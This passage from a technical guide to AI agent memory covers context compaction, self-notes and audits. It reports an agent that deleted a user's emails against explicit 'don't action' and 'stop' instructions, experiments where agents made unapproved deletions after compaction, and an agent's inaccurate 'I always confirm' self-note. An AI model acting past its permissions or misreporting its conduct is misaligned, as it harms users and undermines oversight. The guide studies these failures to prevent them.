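| The model's own, slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
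| The model's own, heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The Llama models acted on their beliefs more consistently when they read them, but Gemma's behaviour lost all relation to its beliefs. None of the models followed altered beliefs well.

In the final test, the models predicted how much they would send in each of up to six rounds to a partner who always returned the same amount ($1, $3 or $5). Predictions mostly got worse the further ahead they were, though Llama 8B's did not when the partner returned $3 or $5.

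These are small models from 2024, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models might be more consistent. Still, a sentence in the prompt changed one model's behaviour but not another's, and a sentence from outside had less effect than one the model had produced itself. An operator who corrects a self-model by hand should therefore check whether the agent's next actions follow the new text.

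### Correcting "I always confirm before sending"

Suppose the office manager once wrote to the purchasing agent, "Get my approval before you send any order" (entry 18 in the log). The agent's self-model contains the sentence "I always confirm before sending." The agent has sent 50 orders, and the log contains a prior approval for 41 of them (82%).

The agent may have written "always" in good faith. A search of the log for confirmations would have returned 41 and no counterexamples, because a missed confirmation leaves no entry. The count therefore has to start from the orders the agent sent. For each order, code checks for an approval from the office manager that covered the order in its final form and arrived before the agent sent it. The agent's own message that it "checked with the office" doesn't count as an approval.

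A single missed approval makes the note "I always confirm before sending" false. If the agent changes "always" to "usually," the note accurately describes the past, but a later session might read it as permission to skip confirmation now and then. The original note combined a rule with a record of past behavior, and each needs its own note.

| Part | Text | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Get my approval before you send any order." (office manager, entry 18) | The office manager; the agent can't edit it |
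| Record | Approval came first in 41 of 50 sends up to 12 May | Code, from the log |
| Possible cause | Six of the nine misses came soon after a compaction | A model, with the basis marked as "inferred" |

This corrects the note but doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Having the ordering tool refuse any order without a matching approval would be more reliable than adding a resolution to the prompt. If most of the misses came after compactions, the summaries are probably leaving out the rule, and the agent needs a better way to carry it over. The office manager should also hear about the nine orders, because suppliers may be working on jobs that nobody approved.

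Correcting the behaviour doesn't correct the note either. If the tool works, the next 50 sends will all have approvals, and a running total would be 91 of 100, which describes neither the old behaviour nor the new. The count should restart on the day of the change, with the old figure kept as history.

The count should also restart when the company switches the agent to another model, because it measured the old model's behavior. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a test for such a switch. The new model passes only if it differs from the old one no more than repeated runs of the same model differ from each other. The paper also warns that an agent's own assessment may be systematically optimistic, and adds an independent judge model and a comparison with known correct answers.

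### The inbox case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) quotes, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. She told it several times to stop but could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

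Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered a compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports, based on Yue's posts on X, that the same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox. If Yue is right, the test could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to need compaction.

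This explanation comes from the user, Yue, who was not certain of all of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and wondering whether she had missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she typed "Stop don't do anything", since that message was new. Reports of the damage also differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, whose description is AI-generated, says it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them.

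Afterwards the agent apologized and told Yue that it had written the approval requirement into its memory as a hard rule. A file is a better place for the rule than a chat message, but the agent could still ignore it.

### How often summaries lose instructions

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the case into an experiment. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. The researchers ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random seeds with five wordings of that message.

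| | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. It had dropped the instruction in 28 of the 30 sessions where the agent deleted emails. The agent therefore deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction and in 8% of those where it had kept it. This makes Yue's explanation plausible, though it can't confirm what happened in her inbox. Repeating the instruction isn't a reliable remedy. In the last row, the user repeated it immediately after the compaction, and the agent still broke it in 13 sessions.

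Wang and colleagues then tested many kinds of instructions, including rules about what the agent may do, what it may reveal and how it should format its answers. They inserted one of 15 instructions at the start of a long session, had a model compact the session, and checked whether the instruction was still there. On average across the compaction methods, the instruction survived 17% of the time. The table shows results for two of the models, each with compaction prompts from Anthropic and from Pi, an agent program. The sessions were 220,000 tokens long for GPT-5.4 mini and 100,000 for gpt-oss-120b.

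| Model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The chat figures probably exaggerate the problem. Wang and colleagues built each long chat by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a compactor could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as obsolete. The results are more convincing for 126 cases from coding projects, where the instruction was real and had been part of the task from the beginning. No method kept the instruction in more than 28.6% of these cases, but losing it did less harm than in the chats. With the best of these methods, a model that read the summary still chose the compliant action 83% of the time, compared with 93% when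 the researchers put the instruction back. The model may have inferred what to do from earlier work in the session.

Summaries of long sessions lose more because they are hardly longer than summaries of short ones. In the tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt wrote about 530 tokens for a session of 10,000 tokens and about 630 for one of 100,000. Retention was around 90% in the short sessions. In the long sessions, the same model kept 36% of the instructions given at the start and 80% of those in the user's last message. The instructions at the start are the most likely to be lost, and people tend to set the rules there.

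Better wording only partly protects instructions. Marking an instruction as important raised its survival rate from 24% to 38% in one comparison. Telling the compactor to preserve such instructions helped more in the chats, where survival rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another, but most were still lost.

A summary can't guarantee to keep everything that will matter, because, like a party note, it can come out the same for two different histories. *KVMem* (2026) makes this point about compaction. With $C$ for the compactor and $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the histories:

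$$C(H_1) = C(H_2)$$

Suppose a purchasing agent could have either of two histories. In one, the office manager tells it to order anything under $500 without asking, and in the other, to ask every time. The summary of either history might be "Getting leaflets for the trade fair; two quotes received." An agent that reads only this summary won't know whether it needs approval.

### Keeping instructions outside the summary

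The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to take standing instructions out of the compactor's hands. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, maintains a separate list of them:

1. After each message from the user, the model reads the message, the agent's previous reply and the current list. It needs the reply to make sense of requests such as "do that from now on".
2. It asks whether the message contains an instruction that would still apply if the user raised an unrelated subject several turns later. It ignores requests that concern only the current task, and leaves out doubtful cases.
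3. If it finds a new instruction, it adds a one-sentence version to the list, together with a short piece of the user's message as evidence.
4. Whenever the program compacts the session, it attaches the whole list after the summary.

The list retained 90 to 95% of the instructions across the three kinds of session. A model that read a summary with the list attached chose the compliant action in 93 to 96% of cases. With the summary alone, it did so in about 54% of cases, little better than guessing between the two actions offered. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds for a session of 100,000 tokens.

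The method was worst at retaining rules about what the agent may do, the kind that mattered most in the inbox case. It kept 88% of them on average and 83% in the chats. The test in step 2 might also have excluded Yue's instruction, because "don't action until I tell you to" arguably concerned only that inbox. The model should keep doubtful cases when they concern anything the agent can't undo, since an unnecessary entry uses a few tokens and may lead to an unneeded question to the user.

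A one-sentence version of an instruction is a paraphrase, so it can change the meaning. "Don't action until I tell you to" could become "Ask before deleting emails", which would let the agent archive them without asking. It is safer to copy the instruction word for word, with its source link, and to add a paraphrase only as an aid to searching. The copy must include any condition attached to the instruction, such as "until Friday" in "don't send anything until Friday".

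The list also needs a way to end an instruction. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, the model only adds entries, so a rule the user withdrew would stay on the list. The agent should record a withdrawal as a separate entry that quotes the user's words and names the instruction it ends. It should never infer a withdrawal from the user's silence or from a message such as "continue".

Simpler measures also help. In VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a maintainer of the program advises users to put lasting rules in files, which survive compaction, rather than in the chat. The maintainer also warns that "Prompts aren't enforcement." Yue could have given the request to an agent that was allowed to read and label emails but not delete them. The best argument for such limits is the 13 sessions in which the agent ignored a restated instruction.

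The summary itself can include a warning. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compares what coding agents are told about their own compaction. Pi opens the new context with a sentence saying that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. Claude Code adds that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. An agent with that information can at least look for missing instructions before it does something irreversible.

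### Goals that rest on false beliefs

Working notes can also preserve things that were never in the log. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the record of its actions, and every 1,000 turns the program compressed the summaries again. The agent also kept a list of three main goals and several lesser ones.

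In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants a special item called TEA, which does not exist in Blue. The model apparently confused the versions and spent many hours trying to find the TEA or give it to the guard. Google calls the worst such cases *context poisoning*, in which false information about the game spreads through the goals and summaries and can take a very long time to remove. In another case, the agent decided that going in and out of a house might make a guard move.

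The program included a critic, another instance of Gemini that read the same context every 25 turns and tried to point out errors. But Google found that the critic contributed to some of the fixations. It had the same training and read the same notes, so it was poorly placed to notice a false belief that came from either. In a second run, the developer told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This prevented several such mistakes, but may have deprived the agent of useful knowledge at a few critical points. The case is an example of how a false goal can persist, but Google gives no counts, so we can't tell how often this happens.

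A goal is harder to check than a claim. "Find the TEA" is an instruction, so a checker that looks for false statements may pass over it. But it assumes that the TEA exists and that the guard wants it, and nothing the agent had seen in the game supported either assumption. A working note should therefore give the reason for each goal, and should distinguish goals that a person set from those the agent chose for itself. For the trade fair, the purchasing agent's working notes might look like this:

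| Part | Note | How it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "We need 500 leaflets at the stand by Saturday." (marketing, entry 702) | Only marketing can change it |
| Agent's own subgoal | Get a quote from a second printer, *assuming* the print shop is short of a driver (entry 640, hearsay) | The agent drops it if the assumption proves false |
| Instruction in force | "Get my approval before you send any order." (office manager, entry 18) | Ends only with an entry in which the office manager withdraws it |
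| Progress | Asked the second printer for a quote at 10:14 (entry 705); no reply yet | Code adds each step from the log |

The progress line records that the agent asked for a quote, because a summary that said "got a second quote" would make the next session skip a step. The subgoal depends on a rumour from May, which the agent could confirm or rule out with one email to the print shop. The Pokémon agent could likewise have written down its assumption about the TEA and a limit on how long to search before questioning that assumption.

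## Checking notes against the log

Source links and labelled fields make a note easier to check, but a model can still fill them in wrongly. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes the note "The agent cancelled order 7 because order 5 arrived late" and links it to entries 431 (the late delivery) and 502 (the cancellation). Both links work, and both events happened. But in entry 498, which the note doesn't link to, the office manager writes, "We don't need order 7 any more." Checking only the linked entries would miss this message.

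### The procedure

The write-time check below would catch the error. It adapts the method Liu and Zhao used in *Memory Is a Derivation* to judge whether notes were sound.

1. Split the note into every claim, relation and qualification it makes. Relations include causes and the order of events. Qualifications include dates, hedges, and whether something has happened or is only planned.
2. Gather the evidence. Start with the linked entries, then search the earlier log for others that bear on the note. Liu and Zhao added up to 12 passages by keyword search, with a limit of 16 in all. Leave out older notes and any entry later than the note.
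3. Ask two separate questions about each part: do the entries establish it, and do they establish its opposite?
4. Store the note if the entries support every part. Otherwise amend it or reject it.
5. Check an amended note again from the first step, and keep the verdict with the note. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a store that does this, and also keeps the checker's confidence and a passage of evidence.

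For the note about order 7, the check gives this result:

| Part of the note | Evidence | Supported? | Contradicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 5 arrived late | 412, 431 | Yes | No |
| The agent cancelled order 7 | 502 | Yes | No |
| The late delivery was the reason | 498 gives another reason | No | Not strictly, since a cancellation can have two reasons |

The rule in step 4 is that the log must support all parts of the note. As a formula:

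$$Y(m, E) = \mathbf{1}\left[\,\ell(o, E) = \text{supported for every } o \in O(m)\,\right]$$

Here $O(m)$ is the set of parts of the note $m$, $E$ is the set of log entries gathered, and $\ell(o, E)$ is the verdict on one part. $Y$ is 1 if the agent may store the note and 0 if not. The note about order 7 scores 0 because one of its three parts fails.

A checker that looked only for contradictions would pass that note and most other bad notes, because outright contradictions are rare. Liu and Zhao judged 631 parts in one round and found that the evidence contradicted four. The write gate that Lam and colleagues propose has this weakness, since it rejects an update only if the update contradicts a set of protected core facts.

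If the search reaches its limit without finding support for a note, the agent should mark the note "unresolved" and search further before rejecting it, because a failure to find support doesn't show that the note is wrong. Later changes don't contradict a note either, though they may make it stale, as when a delivery is late in May and the note is about April.

Amending a note can introduce claims that the original didn't make. The agent can split the note into two sentences without "because", since both follow from the original and the log supports them. But if it writes "because the company no longer needed it", it makes a new claim that needs its own evidence (entry 498). Liu and Zhao point out that "planned" isn't a weaker version of "completed", since people complete things they never planned. Changing "completed" to "planned" therefore needs evidence of a plan.

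### How many bad notes get through

Liu and Zhao took 400 unedited notes that models had written about long conversations, half from the LoCoMo collection and half from HaluMem-Medium. Two instances of a model judged each note separately, and a third settled their disagreements without knowing which instance had given which answer. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

The linked passages were insufficient to support 42.5% of the LoCoMo notes and 51.0% of the others. A search of the earlier history found support for about 60% of these, so a strict check of the links alone would have wrongly rejected more than a quarter of all the notes. Between 17 and 21% of the notes remained unsupported after the search.

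Liu and Zhao next tested whether a model could correctly decide which notes to store at the moment of writing. They used the 391 notes with a settled label, of which 313 had support and 78 did not. Three moderately sized open models made the decisions under three conditions.

| Model | What the checker saw | Unsupported notes stored | Supported notes stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Linked passages | 84.6% | 90.4% |
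| Qwen | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen | Wider history and a list of the note's parts | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma | Linked passages | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemma | Wider history and a list of the note's parts | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama | Linked passages | 83.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama | Wider history and a list of the note's parts | 88.5% | 97.4% |

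Seeing more of the history helped the models keep good notes whose links were incomplete. Gemma, for example, kept 58.0% of these notes when it saw only the links and 95.5% when it saw more of the history. But the models also stored 59 to 90% of the unsupported notes (the paper's abstract gives 89% as the top figure), and the wider history alone increased that share for Gemma and Llama.

Qwen's strictest check keeps about 284 of the 313 supported notes and about 60 of the 78 unsupported ones. This leaves a store of 344 notes, 17.4% of them unsupported, compared with 19.9% with no check. The check removes about 18 unsupported notes but also about 29 supported ones. Qwen decides correctly in 302 of 391 cases (77%), while storing every note would be right in 313 (80%). Even the small improvement over Qwen's check of the links could be chance, since it rests on 18 notes where the two checks disagreed.

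Gemma's strictest check gives the best result in the table. It lowers the unsupported share to 13.5% but loses 19 valid notes. Stronger models may well do better, but Liu and Zhao did not test any.

How much a lost note matters depends on whether the log survives. In a further experiment, Liu and Zhao gave models a correct note, a distorted one or none. A distorted note raised failures by 84 to 93 percentage points on questions the distortion affected, and a missing note raised them by 93 points or more on questions that needed it. But those models could not consult the history. An agent that keeps its log can look up what a rejected note would have told it, so wrongly rejecting a note only adds a search. A false note does more harm because it gives the agent no reason to search. This favours a strict check, provided it catches false notes.

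### True facts in a false combination

One of the unedited notes was about a user called Sharon Brown. In the conversation, she hoped to found a sports academy, and a separate passage described her friends and contacts as generally supportive. According to the note, she "is actively building" the academy with her network's support. Extensive searching found no evidence that she had started building it or that her network supported the project in particular.

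In another case, a man called Tim said he was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months. According to the note, he had been playing the violin for four months. The note passed as supported when checked against only the linked passages, and failed only when the check included the wider history.

Liu and Zhao built 70 sets of test cases, varying whether the evidence was in one place or spread over several passages, and whether it supported the note. When the evidence was spread out, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the unsupported notes when it judged each note as a whole, and 11.4% when it also had a list of its parts.

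They call this the *distributed-evidence paradox*. A checker has to combine scattered passages to recognise many good notes (39 of the 201 notes whose links were sufficient needed several passages together), but scattered, plausible passages also make bad notes look sound. When the researchers replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, in the same positions, Qwen's acceptance of bad notes fell from 65–88%, depending on the form of the check, to 10% or less, so the length of the text doesn't explain the problem.

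Checking each simple claim on its own misses most of these combinations. In a separate set of 512 cases, this method caught 16.5% of unsupported relations with Qwen and none with Gemma or Llama. Asking about the whole note caught 60.8% with Qwen, 93.7% with Gemma and 59.5% with Llama. The list in step 1 therefore needs to include relations such as "for four months" and "because".

The all-parts rule defines a sound note, but the best way to ask whether a note is sound depends on the model. Writing out the claims and the links between them in a compact list worked well with Qwen, but led Gemma to reject all 39 valid notes that drew on several passages. With Qwen, checking each part in a separate call used 2.2 times as many tokens as asking one question about the whole note, and caught half as many bad relations. An operator should try several prompts on notes that a person has labelled, then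 test the best one on notes that weren't used to choose it.

### When finer checks reject good notes

Each extra part also gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly fails 3% of true parts, independently of each other, a fully accurate note passes 91% of the time with three parts and 74% of the time with ten.

Liu and Zhao measured a much steeper loss. They asked models to verify four additional true statements alongside each supported note, without changing the note or the evidence. Qwen's acceptance rate fell only from 99.4 to 98.1%, but Llama's fell from 97.4 to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3 to 2.6%. Liu and Zhao attribute this to noise that builds up with each check. Part of the loss may have a simpler cause. The added statements came from other notes about the same conversation, so the passages shown to the models may not always have supported them, and rejecting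 them would then have been correct.

Short notes are less likely to contain an error because they make fewer claims. A note such as "Six of seven deliveries arrived on time" has little in it that could be wrong. If the agent adds the reason for the delay, the shop's apology and a forecast, one doubtful claim makes the whole note unreliable, so each belongs in its own note.

Notes that match the log at first may stop matching it as a model rewrites them. Liu and Zhao counted how many notes misstated an event's time or status (planned, uncertain or done).

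| | Wrong time, first version | Wrong time, round 4 | Wrong status, first version | Wrong status, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

The set of notes and the writer's settings also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not have caused the whole rise. Still, an agent should check every new version against the log, because comparing it only with the previous version would miss any error carried over from it.

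### Training the writer or asking several times

If checkers miss so much, improving the model that writes the notes might help more. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to update a store of notes. For each new piece of text, it proposed eight updates. A separate model, kept fixed during training, scored each update on whether it kept the important new information, left valid older notes intact and added nothing unsupported. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores was large enough, training made Qwen3-4B more likely to produce the highest-scoring update and less likely to produce the lowest-scoring one. Training also rewarded Qwen3-4B when the finished notes led to correct answers.

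The trained writer left out something important in 8.08% of updates, distorted a fact in 0.14% and invented one in 0.01%. Yang and colleagues report these as reductions of 40%, 79% and 50% from the best rival on each measure. The 50% reduction is a fall from only about 0.02% to 0.01%, so the reduction in omissions matters far more. When they left the verifier's score out of the training, the average result on later tasks fell from 66.3 to 58.7, so the score clearly contributed to the training.

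These error rates aren't directly comparable with the much higher 20% of unsupported notes that Liu and Zhao found, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted only major errors and compared each update with both the new text and the existing notes. A false claim already in the notes therefore counted as support for repeating it. A trained writer may also learn which errors its verifier misses.

A trained writer still needs to be checked during use. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) describes a writer that learns from two model verifiers, which the system switches off after training. The remaining checks include whether an operation refers to valid entries, has source support and fits the budget. The paper keeps these checks separate from verification of meaning.

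The other approach is to ask a checker the same question several times. In *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a model rates five times, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source supports a proposed fact. The system stores the fact if the ratings average at least 0.7. In each test, half of the proposed facts were false.

| Test (Qwen2.5-32B) | False facts in the store | True facts stored |
|---|---|---|
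| Five short invented texts | 1.2% | 100% |
| LoCoMo conversations | 34.1% | 58% |
| Conversations about personal details | 36.7% | 93% |

The first row is close to a best case, and Zhang and Li present it as one. The texts were a few sentences long, and some of the false facts came with a clause contradicting them. On LoCoMo, the percentages correspond to 15 of 50 false facts stored and 21 of 50 true facts rejected. The speakers had often only implied the rejected true facts or spread them over several messages. Other models did better, and with Llama 3.3 70B the false share on LoCoMo was 19.0%.

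Asking the model for ten ratings instead of one improved precision by one or two points at most. Averaging the ratings reduces random variation, but a model that misreads a passage tends to misread it each time.

The two conversation tests also differ from a check against the log because the gate compared each proposed fact with notes already in the store. Zhang and Li had put the correct facts there beforehand, so the tests measure whether a model notices when a proposed fact contradicts a correct note. They don't show how the gate would perform on the first note about a subject, when the conversation is the only evidence.

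### Whether a model can check its own notes

In those tests the writer and the checker were the same model. Research on other tasks gives some reason for caution about this. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models leaned towards accepting wrong solutions when they checked their own work or that of a model from the same family. The more a checker's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models on average favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong.

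Other results are less clear. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models find errors in mathematical arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when checking its own answers, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so those errors may have been hard to see. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker of the three, could not find the errors in the stronger models' work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that four models showed little or no resistance to corrections to their own drafts when a program had confirmed that the corrections were right.

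None of this research used notes and logs. A model can probably find some of its own errors, especially when the evidence is conclusive, but a different model of at least equal strength is probably a safer choice. If only one model is available, it should check the note in a fresh session that includes the log entries but not the reasoning that produced the note.

### Testing a store stage by stage

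Write-time checks miss some errors, so a store also needs later audits. A common method is to ask the agent questions and count the right answers, but a wrong answer doesn't show where the error arose. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests three stages separately, using simulated conversations with 20 users and about 15,000 facts that a good memory system should handle correctly.

The *extraction* test compares the notes from each session with the facts that should be stored. It measures how many of those facts the system recorded and how many of its notes are accurate. It also includes traps, in which the assistant mentions something false about the user and the user doesn't confirm it. The *updating* test checks whether an old note changes when the facts change, and counts correct, wrong and missed updates separately. The *answering* test has 3,467 questions.

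| System | Facts recorded | Correct updates | Wrong updates | Missed updates | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 0.42% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 0.45% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 1.15% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 0.55% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

Chen and colleagues warn against taking a low rate of wrong updates as reassuring, because a system can't update a fact that it never recorded. Memobase made an update, correct or wrong, in only 5.75% of the cases that called for one. It made a wrong update in 0.55% of cases, so nearly one in ten of its updates were wrong. A high score on the traps can also mislead, because a system that stores hardly anything will avoid most of them. Memobase avoided 81% of the traps, and MemOS avoided 45%.

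Several members of the HaluMem team also developed MemOS, which came first in every column here, so the comparison between the stages is more useful than the ranking. Yang and colleagues report the best extraction score on the same data, 69.5 on a measure that combines completeness and accuracy, but their table leaves out MemOS, which scored 79.7.

The answering test runs through all the stages, so a wrong answer can still come from a bad note. To test answering alone, an auditor has to give the model notes known to be correct. This is worth doing because Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, found that a model sometimes made up an answer when the right one was already in its context, an error that rewriting the note would not have fixed.

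The purchasing agent's operator could run the same three tests on the print shop's file. The first is whether the store contains the delay and the warning after order 5. The second is whether the old note "always delivers on time" changes. The third is whether the agent chooses a sensible printer for the trade fair when given a correct delivery record.

### Why a similarity score misses reversals

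Reading notes takes time, so it is tempting to let a program measure how far they have moved from the log. Lam and colleagues define drift in this way. An *embedding* model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Drift is then

$$\delta = 1 - \cos\big(E(M), E(K)\big)$$

where $E(M)$ is the embedding of the notes, $E(K)$ is that of the true record, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. In practice the log would stand in for the true record.

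The drift score can miss a reversal in meaning because a sentence and its negation concern the same subject and share nearly all their words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98. By the formula above, the harmless rewording has a drift of 0.04 and the reversal only 0.02.

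*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose embeddings failed a similar comparison. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) found that a strong embedding model was also poor at separating degrees of certainty, though extra training improved it. An embedding comparison is also likely to miss a change from "hopes to found an academy" to "is building an academy", because the subject stays the same. One of the failures that Yang and colleagues collected shows this kind of error in a stored note. The source text recorded that none of a church's mosaics survived, except in a later description by an abbot. The note omitted the loss and recorded only that the abbot described mosaics covering the walls and dome.

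Lam and colleagues also give a proof that if each rewrite adds at most $\varepsilon$ of drift, and the agent reconciles its notes with the log every $N$ rewrites, drift stays below roughly $N\varepsilon$ however long the agent runs. The proof assumes that each reconciliation removes nearly all the drift so far. Removing that much is the hard part, and they report no experiments on it. An embedding score can flag a note that has changed subject, using little compute, but a good score is never a reason to skip reading a note.

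### How many notes to audit

The most dependable audit is for a person to compare a random sample of notes with the log. The size of the sample depends on the question. To estimate the share $p$ of unsupported notes to within a margin $e$, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

notes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that affects a share $p$ of notes, the auditor needs

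$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Purpose of the audit | Notes to check |
|---|---|
| Estimate a share of about 20% to within 10 points | 62 |
| Estimate a share of about 20% to within 5 points | 246 |
| Find at least one error of a kind that affects 5% of notes | 59 |
| Find at least one error of a kind that affects 1% of notes | 299 |

These figures assume a large store. If the purchasing agent has only 400 notes, 153 are enough for the second row instead of 246.

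Small samples often miss rare errors. Liu and Zhao planned a trial run of 12 notes, with 102 judgements, and required every possible verdict to appear at least once. Contradictions later made up about 0.7% of judgements. At that rate, a trial of this size has a 49% chance of containing none, even if the method works perfectly.

Small improvements are just as hard to detect. Qwen's strictest check reduced the unsupported share from 19.9% to 17.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, an auditor would need about 3,800 notes from before the change and as many from after it. An operator who samples 100 notes before and after will mostly be measuring random variation.

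The sample of notes checked against the log must be random, because an auditor can learn little about the rest from notes that someone picked out as suspicious. It should include rejected notes, or the auditor won't find any that were rejected by mistake. Notes about the same episode often share an error, so checking ten notes about one order gives less information than checking ten about different orders.

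A model can stretch the auditor's time by judging many more notes, if the auditor corrects for its mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{q - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

Here $\theta$ is the true share of sound notes and $q$ is the share of all notes that the model accepts. The model accepts a share $s$ of sound notes and a share $\alpha$ of unsound ones, both measured on notes that a person has checked. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, drawn at random, and separate data for tuning the model's prompt. According to *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), an estimate can stay valid even with a biased judge if people check a random selection, though they have to check more when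 the judge is poor.

Qwen's strictest check would be a very poor judge. It accepts 90.7% of sound notes and 76.9% of unsound ones. If it accepts 88% of a store, the formula gives

$$\theta = \frac{0.88 - 0.769}{0.907 - 0.769} \approx 80\%$$

which is about right for the 391 notes. But the denominator is only 0.138, so an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate shifts the answer by seven. With a judge like this, the auditor would do better to read 246 notes.

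## Marking stale notes and repairing what rests on them

A note can pass every check when it is written and still be false a month later, because circumstances have changed or because the log entry it rests on was wrong. The agent should stop relying on such a note, as it should with one the log never supported, but its next step depends on why the note is false.

| What went wrong | Example | What to do with the note |
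|---|---|---|
| The log never supported it | "Often misses deadlines" | Withdraw it for every purpose |
| Events overtook it | "Always delivers on time", after order 5 | End its period at order 4 and keep it as history |
| It rests on a wrong log entry | "Order 5 was two days late", if someone logged the wrong date | Withdraw it and every other note that rests on the entry |

"Always delivers on time" is still the right answer to a question about the first four orders. The agent can't use a withdrawn note to answer questions about the shop, but the note can help explain why the agent avoided the shop in April. A *bitemporal* database supports both uses by storing the period when each fact was true and the period when the database contained it.

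### The fields a note needs

The note template already has fields for the date the note was written and the period its claim covers. Three more fields let code check whether the note is stale.

| Field | What it holds | Delivery record for the print shop |
|---|---|---|
| Written | When the agent wrote the note | 12 May |
| Period covered | The dates or events the claim describes | Orders 1 to 8 |
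| Last entry seen | The newest log entry the writer had read | 640 |
| Status | Active, doubtful, superseded or withdrawn | Active |
| Replaced by | The identifier of the newer note | None yet |

Each note needs a field for the last log entry the model had read when it wrote the note. The date of writing isn't a substitute, because a model may write a note in May after reading the log only as far as April. If the field in a note about a print shop contains 640, code can list every entry about the shop after entry 640 without calling a model.

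The agent may rely on an *active* note. A note is *doubtful* if something it depends on may have changed. A *superseded* note was true for its period, but a newer note has taken its place. A *withdrawn* note has lost its support.

### Old statements beside new ones

Storing the newer fact isn't enough if the agent also reads the older one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested this with a numbered list of 455 statements in which later statements replace earlier ones. For example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer in the test is Kyd, even though Beaumarchais actually wrote the play.

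For each of 74 questions that had an old and a new answer, the researchers showed a model two versions of a four-statement list. One contained the new statement and three unrelated ones. The other had the old statement in place of one of the unrelated ones. They told the model in the prompt that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

| Model | Without the old statement | With the old statement |
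|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

All 50 wrong answers were the old value. Both models are small, and the old values often match what a model learned in training, which may make a model more likely to repeat them than an old delivery time. But training can't be the whole explanation, since both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when the old statement was absent.

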